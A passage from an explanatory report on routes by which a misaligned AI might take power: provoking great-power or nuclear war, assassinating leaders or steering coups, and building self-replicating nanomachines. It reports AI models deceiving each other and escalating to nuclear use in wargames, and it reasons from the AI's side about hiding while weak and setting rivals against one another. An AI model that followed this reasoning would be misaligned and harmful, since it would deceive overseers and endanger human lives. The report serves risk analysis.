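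The models also deceived each other without being told to. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had said they would. Acting this way builds trust while the stakes are low and exploits it later, much as Clymer's AI does with the company that trains it.

These results don't mean that AI advisers would start a nuclear war in 95% of crises. The states were fictional, and losing a game had no consequences for the models. Some scenarios also encouraged risk-taking, for instance by including a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features. All-out nuclear war was also rarer than the 95% figure might suggest. It happened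 in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

Small changes in a test can also change the result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that models make different decisions when someone rewords a crisis prompt or simply runs it again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same crisis and varied only the language of the prompt. Some of them recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The researchers presented the crisis as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a strike. Only one side in the game had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game outright. A model that picks the winning move in a game may not give the same advice to a president.

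Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to both language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, though the framing of the scenario also had a large effect on the models' behavior.

All this is a good reason not to let current models make decisions in a crisis, and not to rely heavily on their advice. It is much weaker evidence about a misaligned AI that wants a war. The models in these games were trying to win for the state they led. An AI that wanted both states to lose would have to influence two governments at once, and no one has tested that. The persuasion experiments of 2026 also didn't involve officials.

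### What if people and AIs fought each other?

The same theory of war can describe an open conflict between people and AIs. Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity, can plan strategically, and have goals that conflict with human ones. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs, because they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

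Goldstein accepts that both sides would normally gain from a deal, but he expects deals to fail more often than they do between states. One reason is that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. People can count an enemy's tanks, but they have no good way to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores. They would also have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and they might be overconfident because they were used to thinking of AIs as obedient tools.

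A second reason is that AIs keep improving, sometimes suddenly. People would know that an AI that accepts a fair deal today might be able to demand far more next year, just as A fears B in the example above. They would have a reason to attack early, and the AI, expecting this, would have a reason to attack first. The obvious compromises make this worse because they change who would win the next dispute. Agreeing to an off switch weakens the AI, while being allowed to improve itself a little strengthens it.

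Goldstein's third concern is that a war might have no natural limits. He illustrates this with a game. If both sides limit their fighting, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits its fighting, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by limiting its fighting only if it thinks its opponent will more likely than not do the same.

States can often limit a war because they share obvious stopping points, such as a border, a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. An AI might have no civilians to protect and no territory of its own, and its computers might be in human cities. People could find it very hard to propose a limit that the AI had any reason to observe in return.

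Some of Goldstein's remedies are fairly modest, such as better ways of measuring what AIs can do and limits on how fast they improve. He also makes riskier suggestions, such as giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But in Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need a site beyond human reach before they can do anything else. Giving a misaligned AI such a site might remove one cause of war, because the AI could then win without fighting.

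His argument also assumes that both sides know they are in a dispute. If an AI can hide, it doesn't have to bargain or fight openly while it is weak. It could wait, or try to get its possible opponents to fight each other, so that they would suffer the war's losses.

### Would a war help the AI?

A war between great powers could help a misaligned AI. The United States and China together could probably shut down most of the world's advanced computing, but they are unlikely to do so while fighting each other. A long war would also use up weapons they might otherwise turn on the AI.

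A great-power war would probably also speed up the handover of weapons and industry to machines. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect even a peacetime arms race to accelerate the automation of warfare and leave people less time to make decisions in a crisis. In a war, a government that was losing would have even less patience with safety tests and human approval. An AI could gain control of drones and factories simply because generals and ministers asked it to run them, and some of those arrangements might outlast the war.

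But the AI would be putting its own computers in danger. Data centres are large, hard to move and easy to find, and they need a lot of electricity. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China to begin. Clymer's story includes strikes on data centres in China that are running copies of U3. U3 can withstand these strikes only because it has hidden computers elsewhere and has stocked its own bases with hardware. The war might destroy an AI without such reserves, or leave it running on machines that nobody could repair.

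Suppose that an AI has a 30% chance of taking control in peacetime and a 50% chance during a war, provided that its computers survive. Starting the war improves its chances only if the computers have a better than 60% chance of surviving, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. That seems optimistic for a nuclear war between the countries that house most of those computers.

The AI also couldn't be sure of getting the war it wanted. In the Perry World House chapter, Fearon argues that no AI will be able to predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, or whether such a war would turn nuclear. Too many small events affect the result, and much of the information needed doesn't exist anywhere an AI could look. A general can even make an attack harder to predict by tossing a coin to choose where it happens. Fearon allows that better models might improve forecasts, but great-power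 wars are so rare that nobody could tell whether the forecasts were any good.

Payne's games offer a small example, because the models usually predicted each other well but failed when it mattered most. Near the end of one game with a deadline, Claude was well ahead and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A far more capable AI would make fewer such mistakes, but it would be trying to control thousands of machines and frightened people at once, with no chance to practise.

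An AI that only wanted to distract governments for a while might not need precise control, because almost any large war would do. It would probably need more control if the war had to be big enough to cripple armies but small enough to spare chip plants and power stations. U3, the AI in Clymer's scenario, doesn't manage to choose the size of its war, and its two main opponents are allies again within weeks.

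A war would also make people more watchful. Governments check their communications more carefully when they expect enemy tricks, and they may take direct control of important data centres. Both would be bad for an AI that relied on going unnoticed. Fearon notes that cyberattacks may also make both sides more reluctant to begin a complicated military operation, if neither can be sure that its own systems will work.

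A war would be most attractive to an AI that already had protected computers, its own power supply and some way of making replacement parts, though such an AI would have little need for one. War might also appeal to an AI that expected people to shut it down soon, because it would have little to lose by gambling. The war could do enormous damage even if the AI gained nothing from it.

### Wars over AI itself

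States could also go to war over AI without any AI wanting them to. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of a race driven by the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that believed this and saw that it was behind would be in A's position in the four-year example. It would expect to be much weaker soon, and it could put little trust in any promise from the leading state.

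Rendall and colleagues think AI could also lead rivals to disagree about their relative strength. Satellites can count missiles and planes but not AI ability, and tests of that ability are often unreliable. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. Both sides could then believe they had a good chance of winning, as in the example where no deal exists.

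Fearon doubts that being first would bring an advantage that could justify this fear. A country with nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack remains extremely dangerous to invade, however advanced its enemy is. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. To change this, an AI would have to make it possible to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Thousands of things would have to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the whole plan, and the rival could add decoys and hide its weapons better.

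LawAI, a research institute, argues in a commentary that the winner of the race to AGI won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact, but that if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone will be in serious danger, whoever wins.

Fearon's argument is reassuring about what AI could do to deterrence, but leaders might still wrongly believe that AI has undermined it, and a mistaken belief can be enough to start a war. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

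Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a war just to stop a rival's AI programme. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and the United States and China seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. By late 2026 AI was already doing part of the work of improving AI, so leaders may take the possibility of rapid self-improvement more seriously than they did a few years ago. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because of the chips made there.

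Fear of this kind would make it easier for a misaligned AI to provoke a war. In Clymer's story, China's leaders believe a lie that the United States is about to attack their AI supply chains, because they already consider such an attack plausible. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflicts over AI. If rivals knew that an attack would achieve little, they would have less reason to attempt one, and a forged report of an imminent attack would be harder to believe.

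## What could an AI achieve by removing leaders?

Any response to a dangerous AI would depend on decisions that very few people can make. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and in most countries a few senior politicians decide whether to declare an emergency. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that a small number of people also lead the few organisations that develop the most advanced AI. If an AI removed some of these people, the response might come too late, or the survivors might blame the wrong enemy.

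A delay would help an AI most early on, while people could still shut down the computers it ran on. But removing leaders would cause a delay only if they were hard to replace, and researchers have studied what happens when leaders die.

### When an assassination succeeds or fails

Comparing countries that lost a leader to an assassin with countries that didn't would be misleading, because assassins tend to strike in troubled times. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) found that attempts were more than twice as likely during wars. If a government falls after an assassination, it may have been about to fall anyway.

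The two economists therefore compared successful attempts with failed ones. They searched newspaper archives for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts that attackers carried through. Whether the leader survived was often a matter of luck. Hitler escaped an attempt in 1939 because he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train after bad weather kept him from flying.

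If luck decides which leaders survive, the two groups of countries should be alike before the attempts, and any later difference must come from how the attempts turned out. Jones and Olken checked eight characteristics, including whether the country was a democracy, whether it was at war, and how long the leader had ruled. Only population differed significantly, and one such difference among eight could easily arise by chance.

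| Outcome a year after the attempt | Difference when the leader died, in percentage points | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy has become a democracy | 13 more likely | Strong |
| A democracy has become an autocracy | No difference | No sign of an effect |
| A war with over 1,000 deaths continues | 25 less likely | Weak, and not significant after 1945 |
| A smaller conflict has intensified | 33 more likely | Moderate, from few cases |
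| A new war has begun | No clear difference | No sign of an effect |

The effect on autocracies lasted. Ten years after an attempt, they were 19 percentage points more likely to be democracies if the assassin had succeeded than if the attempt had failed. Jones and Olken suggest that autocrats have more power to shape institutions than democratic leaders, who are constrained by elections, courts and parliaments.

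However, three-quarters of assassination attempts fail, and failures seem to have small effects in the opposite direction. For example, an autocrat who survives may tighten control. On average, an attempt changes a country's path towards democracy or war very little, and mostly makes the future less predictable.

An AI might want to delay a government's decisions, an effect these figures don't capture. Jones and Olken measured forms of government and wars a year later, but not whether a government took an extra week to make an urgent decision. A president's death could cause that delay even in a democracy that kept its constitution.

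### Sarajevo in 1914

The most famous killing that led to catastrophe is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were at war. Jones and Olken don't include him in their data because he was not yet the ruler, but they note that their results, taken literally, suggest the First World War might have begun even if he had survived.

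Another member of the group that killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand had attacked him earlier that day and missed. Austria-Hungary already saw Serbia as a threat, and a failed attempt by men with Serbian connections might have given it enough of an excuse for war. But Franz Ferdinand had argued against war with Serbia, so his death also removed someone who favored restraint. We can't tell from one case whether the excuse or the loss of his influence mattered more.

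It is clearer that Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination led to war only because of existing tensions between the great powers. An assassin had killed King George I of Greece a year earlier, and no great power went to war over it. In 1914, Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, Germany promised to support it, and Russia was unwilling to let Serbia fall. An assassination today could similarly destroy the remaining trust between two rivals, which is one way bargaining breaks down and war begins. But it would probably have to happen during a crisis in which each government already suspected the other of planning an attack.

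### Armed groups and states

Governments have killed or captured many leaders of armed groups, which gives researchers more cases to study. In *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, a 2012 policy brief from the journal International Security, Patrick Johnston also compared successful attempts with failed ones. He found 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of them succeeded. Removing a leader raised the chance that the conflict would end the following year by roughly 25%, and governments were almost 33% more likely to win in years when they removed a leader than in years when they tried and failed.

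Losing a leader is much more likely to end a young terrorist group than an old one. *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, another brief from the same journal, by Bryan Price, found that a group that loses its leader in its first year is more than eight times as likely to end as one that doesn't. The effect halves within the group's first ten years and may disappear after about twenty.

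Jenna Jordan is more sceptical. In The Cipher Brief, she reported that across nearly 1,300 cases involving 290 terrorist groups, removing leaders did not generally shorten a group's life or reduce its attacks. Groups with a bureaucracy and popular support were the most likely to survive, partly because they had clear rules for choosing a successor.

Removing a leader can increase violence. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared American drone strikes in Pakistan that hit terrorist leaders with strikes that missed. After a hit, groups carried out 48% to 70% more attacks in three of the next six months. She thinks the best explanation is that new leaders struggled to control their fighters.

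These researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. A group can carry out more attacks this year and still be closer to collapse. But Price and Jordan both found that established organisations cope better with losing a leader. Most states are older and far more bureaucratic than any terrorist group, and many have a legal line of succession. Price adds that removing leaders has largely failed to achieve its aims against state regimes.

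A state can keep functioning after its leaders are killed, as Iran did in 2026. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a number of senior commanders. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) recounts how Iran's institutions kept working, a new supreme leader took over, and the country kept fighting for months. Iran had prepared for such an attack. Its Revolutionary Guard had reorganised in 2008 into 31 provincial commands that could act without orders from the capital, according to *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Toprani and Prochnicki, 2026).

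Azizi (2026) reports in *Tehran Games* that the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, is consolidating power, though he has not appeared in public since the strike. The man he chose to run national security policy has warned that data centres in the Gulf would be legitimate targets if the war resumed. An AI that killed a cautious leader might likewise face a successor more willing to attack its computers.

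By contrast, after the United States removed Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, offered only token resistance to American demands, as Yeganeh notes. Knowing that a leader will be removed is therefore not enough to predict what the successor will do.

Toprani and Prochnicki argue that killing a leader can bring down a regime when power is concentrated in that person, the elite is losing faith, and there is no tested way to choose a successor. They add that severe military pressure makes collapse more likely. Their only clear example is Nazi Germany, where resistance collapsed soon after Hitler's suicide, but Germany had already lost the war by then. They think China has become more vulnerable under Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power and has no visible successor, although its ruling party and army still give it considerable resilience.

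But an AI might not need the regime to fall. After Pericles died during Athens's war with Sparta, Athens remained a democracy but abandoned his cautious strategy. Toprani and Prochnicki conclude that killing a democratic leader can end a policy that depends on that leader's personal authority. If an unpopular agreement to shut down advanced AI depended on one president, that president's death might end it. The death might instead turn the agreement into a cause that no successor dared abandon.

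### Leaders who stay in office

Assassinating a leader starts a search for the culprit and puts everyone else on guard. An AI could avoid both if leaders stayed in office and came to depend on its advice. Officials would keep obeying those leaders, and the AI would not have to predict who would replace them. A failed attempt would also be less likely to expose the AI, because bad advice that a leader rejects can look like an ordinary mistake.

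If Jones and Olken are right that individual leaders matter most in autocracies, an AI would probably gain more from influencing an autocrat than from influencing a president or prime minister who has to persuade a parliament. Autocrats may also have fewer advisers who dare to contradict an AI that the leader trusts.

But this kind of influence would take time, and it could fail without anyone noticing an attack. Leaders often ignore good advice, and many would also consult a different AI. The persuasion experiments of 2026 lasted at most eight weeks, so they provide little evidence about influence that builds up over years. Dependence would become much more dangerous if the leader could not independently check the AI's claims, or no longer had people to carry out a decision the AI opposed.

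### Coups with AI help

Forethought's report describes how people could reach that position by using AI to seize power for themselves. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But they have always needed people to take part, and those people could refuse or warn others. The report describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. All three assume systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when Forethought published the report.

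A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that have singular loyalty, meaning they put that leader's orders above everything else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state demands this loyalty from military robots during a crisis with a rival power, and the army deploys them before anyone has settled how they should respond to an illegal order. A misaligned AI that had replaced the soldiers and officials could obey every order until no people were left who could stop it, and then start refusing.

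Secret loyalty would be harder to notice. The head of an AI company could order its AI workers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until some of them were running military equipment. A misaligned AI that did most of the work of designing its successors could make them loyal to its own goals without any human plotter. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations.

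The last mechanism is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, propaganda, cyberattacks and weapons development. If that AI were misaligned, it would be the plotters' adviser and main source of strength. Their secrecy would also protect it, since fewer outsiders could examine it.

Forethought acknowledges that plotters could unknowingly use a misaligned AI, succeed for a while, and then lose power to it. Plotters would be less likely to use an AI that was obviously misaligned, so it would have to hide its goals from the people who worked with it most closely. Until the AI turned on the plotters, a human dictator would still make the decisions, but might already have dismissed the judges, officers and civil servants who could have resisted the AI.

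The first two scenarios require governments or armies to give AI a great deal of control, which they might do for ordinary reasons, as they might in a great-power war. To make such a takeover harder, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures would also hinder a misaligned AI, unless systems from different suppliers worked together.

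Assassination could still play a part in a takeover like this. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 had also arranged to mobilise the Reserve Army, disarm the SS and install a new government. Toprani and Prochnicki call the assassination the trigger and the coup the mechanism. An AI that already ran much of a country's army and administration would have the means to carry out a coup, and a few days without clear orders might help it take over. Without that control, it would risk discovery, and someone it hadn't chosen would replace the leader.

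## Are nanomachines possible, and could an AI build them?

An AI that started a war or got rid of a president would still need people to run its power stations and repair its computers. Nanomachines might remove that need, because they could build things molecule by molecule, and some designs could also copy themselves. With a test tube of them, an AI could in principle grow whatever equipment it wanted. It wouldn't need robots or factories to start, and the one or two people who helped it wouldn't have to know what they were making. This route needs less outside help than any other, but it relies on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

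### Drexler's factories and Yudkowsky's bacteria

In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that factories could build smaller factories, which could build still smaller ones, until machines were assembling products with atomic precision. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in a 1986 book that he later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He pointed out that all technology, from flint tools to silicon chips, handles atoms in bulk. He proposed "assemblers" that would instead hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. An assembler could build a huge range of things, including another assembler.

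Drexler's more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), contains engineering designs for a gear of about 3,500 atoms and a computer that works by sliding diamond rods. He chose rods over electronics because they were easier to analyse at the time, and he tried to keep his estimates cautious. He later described a computer-controlled factory that sits on a desk. Conveyors carry parts around inside it, and nothing in it moves about freely.

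Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a much more extreme scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect a highly capable AI to kill everyone. The AI designs some proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into a primitive factory, which builds stronger, diamond-like machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a sufficiently capable AI could do at least this well and might find a better method.

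His machines have a harder task than Drexler's desktop factory, whose owner supplies its power and raw materials. They have to find both outdoors, in all weather, and make all their own parts.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence could build nanomachines, but they think it would win without them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book's takeover story deliberately leaves nanomachines out for this reason.

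### Soft machines and stiff ones

Living cells are full of machines made from protein. A ribosome reads genetic instructions and strings small molecules together into a chain that folds into a new protein. Another machine, kinesin, carries cargo around the cell at up to 200 steps a second. Algae about a thousandth of a millimetre wide run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. So self-copying molecular machines are possible, and anyone who wants to design new ones has working examples to study.

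These machines are soft because the forces that keep a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Enzymes and ribosomes also need water to work. Drexler's machines would be stiff and dry, with strong bonds throughout, and no living thing contains a machine like that. An engineer would make them by mechanosynthesis, pushing molecules together so that they bond at a chosen spot.

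Yudkowsky and Soares say nature has no stiff, atom-placing machines because evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful straight away. A protein can often survive a small change and still do something useful, but half of an atom-placing arm does nothing. This is a good answer to the objection that evolution would have found stiff machines if they worked, but it doesn't give an example of one that works.

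Diamond also has drawbacks. According to *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a large diamond crystal is less resistant to impact than some protein materials. Diamond-like parts also give a designer fewer options. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo suggests that they may allow so few arrangements that none can copy itself.

Calculations can show how well a stiff machine would perform without showing how to make it. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell on paper, essentially a microscopic diamond pressure tank. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells, but nobody knows how to build it.

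Yudkowsky's scenario needs both designs, because the soft machines have to build the stiff ones. The best evidence for this step is that cells already make some hard materials. Plant proteins help produce lignin, which strengthens wood, and other proteins help form bone. But cells make these materials without controlling where each atom goes, so the examples are only partial evidence that soft machines could build the stiff ones.

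### Drexler against Smalley

The best-known argument about stiff machines was a 2003 exchange of letters in Chemical & Engineering News between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. Smalley had come to nanotechnology through *Engines of Creation*. According to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he also worried that talk of the dangers of nanotechnology would reduce public support for the field.

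Smalley argued that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that none of his designs had fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them too. An assembler would position whole molecules, and the bonds between their atoms would hold those atoms in place.

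Smalley granted that enzymes do precise chemistry, and asked how a machine could use them. He argued that they work only in water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel or a crystal of silicon. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would have to explain what chemistry it used.

Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. They would position molecules mechanically, bringing the right ones together and keeping the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each device to carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose a different product.

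Smalley wasn't satisfied. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause some reaction, but usually not the one you want, much as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking something Drexler had never proposed. But Smalley was right to ask how many reactions would work, and their letters could not settle that question. The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks little of Drexler's social reasoning, agrees in *My Critique Of Drexler* that physical law allows manufacturing of this kind, though that doesn't show that anyone can find a way to do it.

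### Where molecular engineering stands

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to find a way. They planned to have working mechanosynthesis, complex structures and large-scale parallel assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into what became of the project.

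Almost everything the collaboration published was theory. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage containing germanium, with the carbon pair attached. Tools can't rely on friction at this scale, so titotal compares the job to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away, which sometimes pulls the brick off too. In the simulations, placement with the germanium tool failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

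The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. A diamond surface is so hard to image that the team couldn't have told whether a placement had worked. The collaboration seems to have gradually ended in the early 2010s. In 2023 titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that machines like Drexler's were at least 60 years away at that pace, if they were possible at all.

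Part of this assessment is already out of date. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported mechanically placing pairs of carbon atoms at spots chosen in advance, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Freitas and Merkle are among the paper's 47 authors. The team used silicon instead of diamond, a change titotal had suggested might have worked better.

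A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface, and researchers seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. To avoid this problem, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a method in which specially designed molecules stand on one surface and serve as the tips, while a flat silicon chip moves above them.

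In the 2026 experiments, each of these molecules was a small cage with a germanium atom and a pair of carbon atoms on top, much like the tool in the old simulations. The team first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a reactive spot, and took a protective iodine atom off the molecule. They brought the two surfaces together repeatedly, a little closer each time, and checked the image after every approach. When the surfaces were close enough, the carbon pair bonded to the silicon, and pulling the surfaces apart broke the pair's bond to the germanium.

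This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and built four-carbon chains by adding pairs to ones already in place. The hardest step they reported worked in 27 of 32 attempts. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported that the company could remove silicon atoms as well as add carbon.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* presents these experiments as the beginning of an answer to the question that Drexler and Smalley left open, and they do answer part of it. Mechanical positioning on a dry surface, without enzymes, mostly produced the intended result. But on bare, unprepared silicon, the carbon ended up in many different arrangements, much as Smalley would have predicted. Only a few reactions have been shown to work so far.

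The 2026 experiments are very far from a self-copying machine. Freitas has estimated that a basic one would need at least 70 million atoms. At two atoms per placement, building it would take 35 million placements, or 67 years at one a minute. If the builder couldn't correct mistakes, it would need an error rate of about one in 50 million placements to have an even chance of making a perfect copy. The most reliable step in the experiments failed twice in 73 attempts. The experiments also took place at −269°C, in an instrument enormously larger than anything it built. Researchers may learn to repair errors and run many tools at once, but they haven't done either at anything near the required scale.

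Soft machines are much further along. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Researchers can also fold DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA robot to attack tumours in mice. None of this is close to a factory that could build stiff machines.

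### How fast could nanomachines multiply?

If somebody did build one machine that could copy itself, the rest could happen quickly. Suppose it weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium. To reach a kilogram, its descendants have to grow in mass by a factor of 10¹⁵, and

2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

so it takes about 50 doublings. With a doubling time of 20 minutes, which the fastest bacteria can match, that is 17 hours. With a doubling time of a day, it is 50 days. Another 50 doublings would bring the total to roughly the mass of all the carbon in living things.

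*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints an example Drexler gave in 1986. If a replicator copies itself in 1,000 seconds and each copy does the same, there are 68 billion replicators after ten hours, and together they weigh a ton in less than a day. Freitas and Merkle point out that real replicators would wear out or get damaged, so this growth wouldn't continue indefinitely.

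Szabo gives a reason to expect the slower doubling times. Bacteria can multiply in minutes because other organisms have already made much of what they need. Lichen may be the simplest truly self-sufficient organism, and it grows slowly. A machine that had to make all its own parts from air and sunlight might replicate slowly for the same reason.

Fast growth also takes a lot of power. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumes that building a kilogram of nanomachines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Growing from half a kilogram to a kilogram in 20 minutes would then give off about 42 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 electric heaters, from a mass that fits in a bucket. Over a day, the same growth would give off only about 580 watts.

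Freitas focused on the worst case, in which replicators eat every living thing on Earth. Waste heat is the tightest limit. In one of his examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds until they have used up 0.001% of living matter. They then have to slow down to keep the Earth's average temperature from rising above 27°C, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. If they had to keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas thought people would notice at once, the whole process would take about 20 months. Scarce elements could slow them further, since some designs need far more sulphur than living things contain. He concluded that people who kept watch would have early warning in every scenario he examined.

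Yudkowsky and Soares cite a more alarming estimate from the same paper, that airborne machines using only sunlight and air could darken the sky in less than three days. Freitas thought machines made almost entirely from the main elements in air were possible in theory but would be very difficult to build.

His heat limits are more reassuring about the survival of the biosphere than about disempowerment. In the 27°C example, heat doesn't slow the machines down until they weigh about 50 million tonnes in total. An AI that wanted a hidden workshop or its own first power station could stop building them long before that.

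### Could an AI skip the experiments?

All this arithmetic assumes a working machine. Yudkowsky and Soares think that getting one mostly takes thinking, and that the testing needn't take long. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they accept that an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people won't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster, because it still has to wait for results. But they argue that it can often reduce the number of results it needs by thinking harder. It might find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many tests at once, or build something that works whichever of its guesses is right.

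One of their examples is Einstein's theory of gravity. The eclipse test came years later, in 1919, but the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful reader didn't have to wait for the eclipse. Another is space probes. Engineers get very few chances to experiment with a probe, so they put much more thought into getting it right beforehand.

How much this helps depends on how many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If an AI needs 200 experiments in a row and each takes a week, the work will take nearly four years, however fast the AI thinks in between. If better thinking cuts the number to 20, the work will take less than five months.

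The number is probably large for stiff machines. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms but can solve them only approximately for anything complicated. titotal notes that a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One reader replied that a patient AI could wait weeks or even months if nobody noticed it. But the approximations can also be wrong, as the two conflicting simulations of the germanium tool show, and then somebody has to do the experiment. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed.

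The long attempt to place carbon atoms offers some evidence for each side. Damian Allis, one of Cowie's co-authors, had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before announcing these results, according to Future Timeline (2026). A tool much like the one the theorists had simulated then worked in the laboratory. But the theorists had worked for years on calculations for diamond, and didn't foresee that the experimenters would be unable to see what they were doing. Einstein's example doesn't help much here, because he was looking for a general law, while experimenters have to deal with one awkward surface after another. Space probes aren't a perfect comparison either, because engineers build them from parts they have tested thoroughly on the ground.

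Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is protein folding, which critics of his scenario doubted even a superintelligence could predict until AlphaFold 2 did it. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset. The main results that Cowie and colleagues report come from 351 attempts, all with one type of molecule on one type of surface. An AI would have plenty of data for designing proteins, but it would have to collect for itself most of the data needed to get from proteins to stiff machines.

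An AI could instead settle for soft machines, for instance by redesigning living cells. Some of titotal's readers said this would be enough to kill everyone. They may be right, but such machines would be very similar to engineered pathogens, so safeguards on biological research would apply to them.

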